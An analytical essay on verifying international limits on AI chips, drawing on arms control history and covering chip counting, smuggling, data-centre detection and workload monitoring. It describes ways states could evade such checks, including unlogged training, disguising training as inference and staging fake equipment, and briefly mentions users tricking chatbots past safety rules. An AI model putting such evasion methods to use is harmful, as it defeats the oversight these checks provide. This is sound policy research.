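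In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators found a way to verify a ban on land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres while limiting what inspectors could learn. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. It later proposed intrusive inspections at a single factory, with a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

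Coe and Vaynman rely partly on internal records of officials weighing what inspectors might learn, which are better evidence than the outcomes alone. But a government that doesn't want a limit can always say that inspections threaten its security. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that adversaries must be willing to negotiate before anyone can work out how to enforce an agreement.

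Catching a cheat also achieves little if nobody responds. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. In the example above, if B expected to lose only 1 point when caught, inspectors would need an 86 per cent chance of catching it to deter it, and even the intrusive inspections fall short of that.

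### Telling military uses from civilian ones

Almost every military technology also has civilian uses, which makes cheating easier to disguise. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) proposes two tests of how much this matters. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which depends on what the equipment looks like, how people make it, where they put it and how quickly they can convert it. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If both use it widely, inspectors checking one weapon may also learn about many others and about trade secrets.

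| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few technical obstacles to a deal | Warships, tanks and aircraft: limits possible, with few or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: limits possible, with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, biotechnology: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

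Limits on a technology can become easier to verify over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles, but Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known launch centres. The Americans then stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe stress the change in the rockets. Both probably helped, since clearer photographs would have been of little use if missiles and space rockets had still looked alike.

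Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies over 29 periods and judged that 23 of the periods strongly supported their theory. They themselves classified each technology and rated how well the outcome fitted, so other researchers might find strong support in fewer periods. The result is clearest in the dead zone, where only one of the five technologies, biotechnology, had an agreement, and that agreement has no inspections.

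### Where AI chips belong

AI chips do badly on both tests. A chip in a bank's data centre can be identical to one in an army's, come from the same factory and sit in a similar building. Its owner can switch it from civilian to military work by loading different software. The chips also have many uses, from choosing advertisements to planning military campaigns. An inspector who examined the software on a large cluster might learn how a company trains its models or copy a model's parameters. If each side were also considering sabotaging the other's data centres, as in the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the inspector could learn how to sabotage the one being inspected.

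Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges" for these reasons. They suggest that governments limit what states do with the technology instead of what they own. For example, rivals could promise not to use AI to attack each other's power grids. Each side would notice a violation without inspecting the other's computers, but only after the damage was done.

Their study didn't test this prediction on chips, because it left out parts of weapons, such as microprocessors. They thought that most of the technologies they left out would belong in the dead zone, that no state had agreed to limit any of them, and that states had little to gain from doing so. Governments may have more to gain from limiting AI chips if they come to fear what a rival could train on them.

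A treaty could also avoid the problem of telling military from civilian use by limiting all advanced AI chips, whoever owns them. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility for the years between the world wars, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles. Inspectors would not have needed to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but the cost to the economy would have been enormous. A cap on the growth of AI computing would cost less than that, but companies would still lose a great deal. Inspectors would also have to tell AI chips from other chips. This is easier than judging how chips are used, although graphics cards like the ones that Chinese companies ordered by the million make that distinction harder too.

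### Four agreements compared

The agreements below differ in what they limited, how easily members could check and how they ended.

| Agreement | Main limits | How members checked | Who cheated | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 525,000 tons of large warships each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 each for France and Italy | Spies and press reports | Italy and Japan built some ships over the size limits | Expired at the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice |
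| US–Soviet missile agreements, 1972 | About 1,050 American and 1,600 Soviet land-based launchers; 200 defensive missiles each | Satellites and other intelligence | The Soviet Union built a forbidden radar | Launcher freeze expired in 1977; the United States left the other treaty in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No weapons, but no numerical limit on germs for peaceful work | No inspections | The Soviet Union, on a vast scale | Still in force |
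| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | No nuclear weapons for members other than five recognised powers | International inspectors | Iraq, Libya and North Korea, among others | Members extended it indefinitely in 1995 |

The naval treaty was the easiest to check. Its text, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), names every battleship each navy could keep. No new one could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches. Navies had six months to make their surplus ships unfit for war and 18 months to finish scrapping them. Battleships took years to build, usually in plain view, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of a new one. The treaty also barred owners from preparing merchant ships for conversion into warships, though they could strengthen the decks for guns of up to 6 inches.

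Japan accepted a smaller fleet in return for limits on its rivals. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet and so become less of a threat. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new bases on many of their Pacific islands.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but not the number of cruisers, so the powers competed by building more of them. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in 1930, stopped them from laying down replacement battleships until the end of 1936. By then Japan wanted naval equality with the United States and Britain, but they refused. In 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and it then built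 a battleship nearly twice the old size limit. The treaty failed because Japan no longer accepted its terms, not because its members couldn't detect a violation.

The American and Soviet agreements of May 1972 also relied on each side's own intelligence. One froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, let each country defend two sites with up to 100 missiles each, and a 1974 change reduced this to one site. Both governments promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. But the freeze did not limit warheads, and both countries fitted missiles with several warheads each, adding thousands to their totals.

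In 1983 American satellites spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a location the ABM Treaty prohibited. Moscow denied any violation until 1989, then agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty survived the dispute and ended only when the United States withdrew to build a defence against smaller missile forces such as North Korea's.

It may have lasted partly because it served several aims. Such a treaty can keep its supporters even when one aim fades. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the historian John Maurer argues that President Nixon's officials pursued disarmament, stability and an American advantage in the same negotiation. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adds that arms control helped the United States and the Soviet Union protect their joint dominance over other states.

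Biological weapons are much harder to check than missile silos. The 1972 convention bans germs and toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification, but it sets no specific limits on amounts. A small sample can grow into a large stock within days, in the same kind of tank that makes vaccines. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

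The Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected cheating but learned the full scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Members later negotiated a draft inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001, saying that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose military and business secrets. By that assessment, the draft met neither of Coe and Vaynman's conditions.

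The convention has nonetheless outlasted the Soviet Union, and most of its members don't seem to have biological weapons. They may have forgone them partly because the weapons are unpredictable and of limited use in battle, so members' compliance is weak evidence of how well the convention works.

Nuclear safeguards are the best precedent for controlling an industrial technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear weapons, while every other member promised to have none. Plants that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so intelligence agencies can't tell a plant's purpose from a photograph. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore compares each country's records with its own measurements. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly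 enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. If such material is almost ready to use in a bomb, the agency aims to detect a loss of that size within about a month.

Countries could accept these visits because reactors reveal little about their armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants. But Vaynman and Volpe found that the officials raised no concerns about military secrets beyond the nuclear programme, and that they saw a benefit in showing Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

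The inspection system under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has had serious failures. Iraq ran a secret programme at undeclared sites, which inspectors discovered only after the 1991 war. The IAEA responded in 1997 with an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb three years later. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them. Inspections are only part of the reason, since American alliances and pressure on would-be nuclear states also helped keep the number low.

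### Does counting suit a technology like AI?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy in July 2026, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call it a "category error" to apply the "count-and-cap" method of arms control, used for missiles and warships, to AI. They see AI as a general-purpose technology in which states compete over chips, factories, engineers and electricity. The same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and an inspector who counted the equipment would see no difference. They conclude that computing time, models, talent and electrical power are all unsuitable for inspections or ceilings.

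They also think that China would sign an agreement intending to cheat, while American courts would hold American companies to it. They want Washington to deny China chips and chipmaking tools instead. According to a note at the end of the article, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing the count-and-cap objection, and the ideas in that section came out of one author's conversation with the model.

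Software is hard to limit because it is easy to copy and can serve many purposes. Most everyday military AI is also hard to limit, since a drone can carry a small chip that no treaty on data centres would cover.

Chips are physical objects that people can count, and training a frontier model takes a great many of them. Dodge and Hochberg call hardware the most visible of the chokepoints they want to use against China. Their policy would cover chips that buyers already have, so American officials would need to know where those chips are. They describe how smugglers and cloud customers get round today's controls, and similar evasion could weaken a treaty as well as their plan. A treaty might have the advantage that the buyer's government would have agreed to let inspectors in.

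Nuclear safeguards also show that inspectors can track an ingredient with both peaceful and military uses without banning the industry that needs it. Dodge and Hochberg reply that "Atoms for Peace", the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology, sometimes helped countries to build bombs. That is a good reason not to hand out advanced chips in exchange for promises, but a treaty could cap chips without sharing any. The comparison is weaker on scale, since the world has around 440 working power reactors and many millions of AI chips. Chips are also far easier to move.

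A count still wouldn't show what the chips are doing. A limit on numbers would also push competition into whatever it didn't cover, as the naval treaty did with cruisers and the missile freeze did with warheads. Companies would try to make each permitted chip faster, so a treaty would have to count computing capacity as well as chips. They would also look for better algorithms. If the computation needed to train a model of a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a country capped at 5 million H100e could do as much after two years as 45 million can do today. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap or accept that it restrained them less each year.

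The rivals would also have to agree on how much compute each could have. The United States hosts far more AI compute than China, so a freeze would preserve the American lead, and an equal cap would force the United States to give up most of its chips or let China catch up. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted 60 per cent of the American allowance for battleships, and twelve years later it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

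## Can a country's AI chips be counted?

Before the United States and China could bargain over how much compute each may keep, they would have to agree on how much each has. Counting AI chips looks promising because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones and each chip has its own identifier. But estimates of China's compute range from under 1 million to more than 4 million H100 equivalents, and a treaty would need a much more precise figure.

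### From the factory to the scrapyard

Most AI chips start as part of a silicon wafer at TSMC. A factory then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a step called packaging that TSMC also dominates. Only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply the memory in quantity. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 classification of ways to enforce AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to its data centre because there are so few suppliers.

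AI chips are easier to count by the high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging they use than by the wafers they are made from. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of advanced processor production. Phones and laptops account for much of the rest of that production, so a few thousand extra wafers of AI chips could easily go unnoticed.

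Factories could also underreport how many working chips they get from each wafer. A wafer has room for roughly 60 chips the size of an H100, and some come out faulty. A factory that got 45 good chips per wafer and reported 40 would hide one chip in nine. Inspectors could catch this by comparing records, because a factory that bought enough memory for 45,000 chips and declared 40,000 would have to explain the difference. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a rough version of this check, which compares estimated chip sales with the supply of components. Inspectors with access to factory accounts could do it much more accurately.

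Chips become harder to count once they are on sale. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that customers buy from Nvidia, from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or from resellers, which are mostly small firms around the world. Under American law, Nvidia isn't responsible for where a reseller sends its chips unless Nvidia knows of a planned violation, although it can't ignore warning signs. Most buyers abroad don't have to keep an inventory for the US government.

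Chips also break. The operators of one fleet of 1,056 Nvidia chips replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a country with 5 million chips would scrap 22,500 a year, and it could build up a reserve by reporting working chips as broken. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore proposes checking the location and owner of random samples of chips from manufacture until destruction.

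Records of the chips China imports exist in Taiwan and the United States, where Beijing can't alter them. SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, makes most of Huawei's newer processors, so most of the records for those are in China. To check them, foreign inspectors would have to work inside SMIC's factories, where they might learn trade secrets. The resulting uncertainty is small for now. If Huawei produces 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia this year, a 10 per cent error in estimating Huawei's output equals 0.4 per cent of Nvidia's. The uncertainty will matter much more if China comes to make most of its own chips.

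Koopmanschap and Barten think factories for frontier AI chips are still too large and complex to build in secret. If they are right, undeclared output from known factories is the bigger problem.

### What smuggling does to the count

Smuggled chips are hard to count because the people who move them falsify the records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

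The researchers combined two estimates. For the first, they added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e. They reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The result was about 530,000 H100e. For the second, they multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each seemed to sell, which gave about 700,000 H100e.

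The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25 per cent, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion. If investigators have found 200,000 smuggled chips, the total is 800,000 at a detection rate of 25 per cent, 250,000 at 80 per cent and 2 million at 10 per cent.

Other estimates are broadly similar, but they aren't independent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 alone at around 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS, 2025). ChinaTalk's analyst built on that figure to estimate 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI used part of the think tank's method.

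Customs data provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, although countries sometimes classify the same goods differently.

The largest prosecution shows how smugglers can also fool inspectors. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected to Super Micro, accusing them of setting out dummy equipment for audits. Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a Southeast Asian company allegedly ordered $2.5 billion of servers at the direction of two of the men, and that at least $510 million of the servers went to China.

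According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the indictment describes a recording, made the day before a government inspection, in which one defendant, Willy Sun, and several others used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. Sun pleaded guilty in November. Another defendant, Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third is still at large.

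Other cases are smaller but still involve a lot of compute. On 1 October federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). In August prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips. 74 of the servers allegedly reached China.

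Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, came under suspicion partly because it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, though no court has established that. On 23 November, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

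### The first declaration

Inspectors who tracked every new chip would still have to find the chips companies bought before the agreement. A draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives each country 120 days to register every cluster with the computing power of 16 or more H100s and move its chips to declared sites.

Inspectors would have to check those registers against older records, which count different things. An export licence shows how many chips a company may sell. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Customs filings show which chips left a country but not which ones later broke or moved. Sales accounts usually identify the buyer but not the building where the chips are installed. Koopmanschap and Barten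 calculate from Epoch AI's data that public sources link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100 equivalents to a particular company. Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, has found the data centres that house about 15 per cent of the total.

A 1 per cent error in a world total of 20 million H100e is 200,000 H100e. In one cluster, that would be enough for a training run slightly larger than the biggest with a published estimate. But the missing chips might be scattered among thousands of owners, which would make them much less useful. For China, the uncertainty is far greater than 1 per cent. The estimated range for smuggled chips alone is 1.3 million H100e wide, which is more than Chinese companies openly owned at the end of 2025. Those companies might also hesitate to declare smuggled chips if doing so exposed their suppliers to prosecution, so a treaty might need to offer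 an amnesty.

Nuclear inspectors have also had to check whether a country declared its whole stock. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared its enriched uranium. In 1993 it admitted that it had secretly built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart. The IAEA had to work out whether the country had kept any uranium back. Inspectors studied years of operating records from the enrichment plant, interviewed staff and calculated how much the plant could have produced. The figures didn't balance at first, but after more work the agency concluded that the declaration was consistent with what the plant could have produced, allowing for the uncertainty in such old data.

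In 1992 North Korea declared that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, in 1990. Inspectors' samples pointed to at least three occasions. Plutonium slowly turns into americium, so the inspectors could tell from the samples when it had been purified. In 1993 the IAEA asked to visit two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, though it suspended that decision a few months later. In 1994 it unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of how much plutonium the reactor had made.

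South Africa's account was easier to check mainly because its government had given up the bomb and wanted others to believe it. Rivals that agreed to cap their chips would still be competing, so they would have less reason to be open. Inspectors also can't date chips by radioactive decay, as they can plutonium, and examining a thousand chips wouldn't help them count a thousand more in another city. But while South Africa kept its own production records, Nvidia and TSMC hold theirs outside China, so inspectors could check a Chinese declaration of imported chips more easily than one of chips made in China.

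### Finding chips that are running

Working chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it is often the best sign of a data centre. A site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts. It can fit into a building of 2,000 square metres, but the cooling towers or large chillers it needs would look odd on one that small. One researcher's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100e fit inside a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites down to about 10,000 H100e. They acknowledge that this limit comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

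Electricity records can show a heavy load that hardly changes between day and night. Cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and chemical plants have similar loads, so inspectors can't identify an AI data centre from the records alone. They would also need help from the power company, and an owner could avoid the check by generating its own electricity.

People who order, install or maintain the chips may know what a building contains when a photograph can't show it. The full scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden until a defector revealed it. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). But informants come forward unpredictably, and a small site employs few people who could inform on it.

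These methods work less well against a state that hides its data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out, although the upper end would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a cluster of 100,000 H100e on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be a serious problem. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Satellites would probably miss the heat from an underwater site but could spot the shipyards and cable-laying ships during construction. Teague and colleagues therefore consider underground sites and disguised factories more likely.

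### Chips in storage

Most of these methods depend on power or heat, so they can't find unused chips in a warehouse. Stored chips also take up little space. A server with eight H100s has a volume of about 0.15 cubic metres, so 200,000 chips would fill less than 4,000 cubic metres before packaging and would fit in an ordinary warehouse.

Purchase records and informants are the best ways to find such a stockpile. Reuters learned of the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong from two sources. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a possible agreement under which countries could keep such chips only in declared factories, data centres, storage sites and disposal sites, or briefly in transit. An undeclared stockpile would then be a violation even if the chips had never been switched on, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove what the owner planned to do with them.

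Avellar and Grunewald describe a check that could work for registered chips in storage. An inspector picks serial numbers at random, and the owner has a day or two to send those chips to a nearby embassy or trade office. If 1 per cent of the registered chips are missing, a request for 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. This holds whether the register lists 100,000 chips or 10 million. The inspector would have to switch on the returned chips and check their built-in electronic keys, because stickers are easy to swap. Random requests cannot find chips that were left off the register.

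A hidden stockpile of chips becomes easier to detect when its owner installs them, since a large cluster needs a building with power and cooling. But the warning may come late, especially if the owner already has an empty data centre. Inspectors would therefore need to watch unused data-centre capacity as well as chips.

### Using signal delays to locate a chip

Engineers can check roughly where a running chip is by timing its signals. A server at a known location sends the chip a random message, and the chip returns it with a digital signature that only its secret key can produce. The distance between them can't be more than

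distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed.

The time a chip takes to reply to a server can show that the chip is nearby. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a genuine reply after a round trip of 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away, or 300 at the speed of light in a vacuum. Either way, it can't be in mainland China. A slow reply doesn't show that a chip is far away, because a nearby chip can have a slow connection and an owner can add delay on purpose.

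In one test, 167 servers placed an Nvidia V100 within 270 kilometres of its declared site, according to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026). The same study placed a newer B200 within 44 kilometres. That is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in.

The check fails if someone extracts a chip's key or takes control of the servers that do the timing. Unusually fast private links can also cause errors in a system calibrated on ordinary internet speeds, but not in one that uses the speed of light as its limit. Chips that are in storage or disconnected don't reply. An inspector could investigate every chip that stopped replying, but many would be broken or on a secure network with no outside connection.

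Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the method would cost under $1 million for software development and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers, which Nvidia could easily afford.

A bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location of exported AI chips or monitoring inventories of them. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put the act in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. An industry group that included Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can report where their Nvidia chips are.

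The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that compulsory location features could give hackers a new way into the chips. The risk depends on the design, since an attacker could do less with a function that only answers timing requests than with one that can also shut a chip down. The bill would give Washington information about exported chips but give Beijing none about chips in America. China is unlikely to trust a system that depends on Nvidia's keys and servers, so a treaty would need technology that both governments could examine.

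### How ready the methods are and what cooperation they need

Koopmanschap and Barten classify ways of finding hidden data centres partly by the cooperation each needs. The table adds methods for checking declared chips, with Avellar and Grunewald's judgements of how established those methods are. The last column follows from how each method works.

| Method | Cooperation needed | Readiness and main limit | Can it find or check stored chips? |
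|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | None | In use; unreliable below about 10,000 H100e | No |
| Aircraft and drones | Access to airspace | In use; sharper pictures, but only of the outside | No |
| Electricity records | Help from power companies | Available; other industries look similar | No |
| Sales records and informants | Varies | In use; often lead to an owner rather than a site | Yes |
| Inspections on site | Entry to the building | Established; people can stage fake equipment | Yes, at known sites |
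| Random return of chips | Owners send them in | New; needs a complete register | Yes, if registered |
| Signal timing | Owners keep chips connected | New; early versions exist | No |

Methods that need no cooperation are best at finding large, active data centres. To check stored chips, inspectors usually need a register and an owner who lets them in. They could use satellites to choose which buildings to visit. A state that refused such visits would at least show its rivals where to look more closely, as North Korea did in 1993.

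Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialised AI chips, so their limits don't cover graphics cards like the 3 million that Chinese companies ordered. They expect searching for hidden sites to fail before tracking new chips does, because better algorithms will make smaller clusters dangerous. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a training run that takes 100,000 H100e today would take about 11,000 in two years. That is close to the size at which satellites begin to miss even data centres that nobody is trying to hide.

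## Can inspectors tell what AI chips are being used for?

A cluster of AI chips can switch between training a forbidden model, answering customers' questions and planning an air campaign without anyone moving a chip. The owner knows what the cluster was used for but has good reasons to hide the evidence, which may include trade secrets, war plans and the model's parameters.

Inspectors need to know whether the chips' owner did the work it reported, and whether the chips were used for anything else. Most methods help answer only one of these questions.

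### Recomputing a sample of the work

Many current proposals build on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). In its scheme, software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters in the chip's memory. The developer would keep records of how it had produced those parameters, and governments would track new chips so that nobody could build up a large, untracked stock.

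An inspector can test the developer's records by repeating a small part of the training. Suppose the developer saved the parameters after every 1,000 training steps. The inspector loads the parameters from step 40,000, runs the declared code on the declared data for another 1,000 steps, and compares the result with the saved parameters from step 41,000. A large difference means the records are false. Small differences are normal, because chips can add the same numbers in different orders, which slightly changes the rounding.

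As with the random return of chips, the inspector only has to check a random sample. If 1 per cent of the segments are forbidden, 300 independent checks give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. For a log of 100,000 segments, that means recomputing 0.3 per cent of the work. If only 0.1 per cent are forbidden, the inspector needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

Inspectors also have to recognise forbidden work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a rule that lets companies run capable models but not use them for certain research. A user could disguise research requests as harmless ones, much as people trick chatbots into ignoring their safety rules. Military planning is similarly hard to recognise, because a request to schedule fuel deliveries looks much the same from an armoured division as from a supermarket.

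To repeat a segment, the inspector's computer needs the developer's parameters, data and code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, suggests doing this in a "trusted cluster", a small data centre that both sides help to secure. The inspecting side supplies and guards the chips, so the developer can't fake the results. The developer's side controls what leaves the building, which might be a single "pass" or "fail". In 2025 Baker and colleagues listed building such clusters as an open problem, and warned that a developer might invent convincing records of a training run that never took place.

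### Work that never enters the log

If the developer trains the forbidden model at night and doesn't log the work, all 300 checks will fall on honest records. Inspectors will have no chance of finding the forbidden work, and more checks won't help. They therefore have to compare the logged work with how much the chips could have done.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a data centre could show that it has too few unexplained chip-hours to have violated an agreement. For example, 100,000 H100s provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If training runs of 10^26 FLOP were forbidden, one such run would take about 69 million chip-hours at 40 per cent of the chips' rated speed. If inspectors can confirm what 147 million chip-hours were used for, just over two-thirds of the total, the site can't have completed the forbidden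 run on its own.

This is much harder for a whole country. Five million H100e provide 10.8 billion chip-hours in the same period, and the forbidden run needs only 0.6 per cent of them. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the country's chip time, including the hours when chips were idle or broken. A cheat would have to spread the run over many sites and pass data between them, which slows training, but Scher and Thiergart expect developers to get better at training this way. If the agreement set a higher limit of 10^27 FLOP per run, inspectors could leave about 6 per cent of the time unexplained.

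### Watching the traffic

Chips training a large model together constantly exchange data. A network tap, a device on the cables between them, could show whether the traffic fits the declared work. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware to add them. Taps between servers are easier to install but reveal less. Even one of those could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it could store only samples of the traffic. According to Baker and colleagues, proving from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program is an unsolved problem.

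*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes putting the device where a data centre connects to the outside world. For every message that enters or leaves, the device computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the message. Inspectors receive only the hashes, which reveal practically nothing about the content, and the owner stores the messages. Inspectors can later pick some hashes at random and ask the owner to send the matching messages to a secure facility for checking. The owner can't substitute altered versions, because their hashes would be different.

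Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. The owner can split the light in the optical fibre to copy everything the device sends to the inspectors and confirm that it sends only hashes. The device also evens out the timing of messages and rewrites parts of their headers where the owner could hide data.

The gateway is meant to stop the results of hidden training from leaving the data centre unnoticed, but it doesn't stop the training itself. Guards would still have to make sure that nobody carried the results out on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification rather than a working device, and they estimate that a demonstration model would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

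A simpler option is to restrict the traffic between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to everything else. Customers would hardly notice, because text answers are small. But training a model with 100 billion parameters across several such groups could mean sending about 200 gigabytes at every step. Inspectors would have to see the wiring but not the code. The method is less effective against training that rewards a model for completing tasks, because much of that work is generating text, which slow links can carry.

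### Measuring power

An inspector can measure a chip's power use with their own sensor, without relying on software that the owner controls. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples of its current. A program sorted the samples into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models it hadn't seen before. Training stands out mainly because the chip updates the model's parameters at the end of each step, which briefly lowers the power it draws.

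Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 per cent. Tested on each disguise after learning from examples of the others, the program caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. The fourth hid small updates among long stretches of ordinary inference, and the program caught it only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. An extra rule raised that to at least 98 per cent, but they designed the rule for this disguise, and a government would presumably keep its best disguise secret.

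Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a program to recognize only permitted work and raise an alarm at anything else, so he did not have to anticipate disguises. On one H200 chip, the program caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted inference, usually within a few seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours, though the chip was idle for most of that time.

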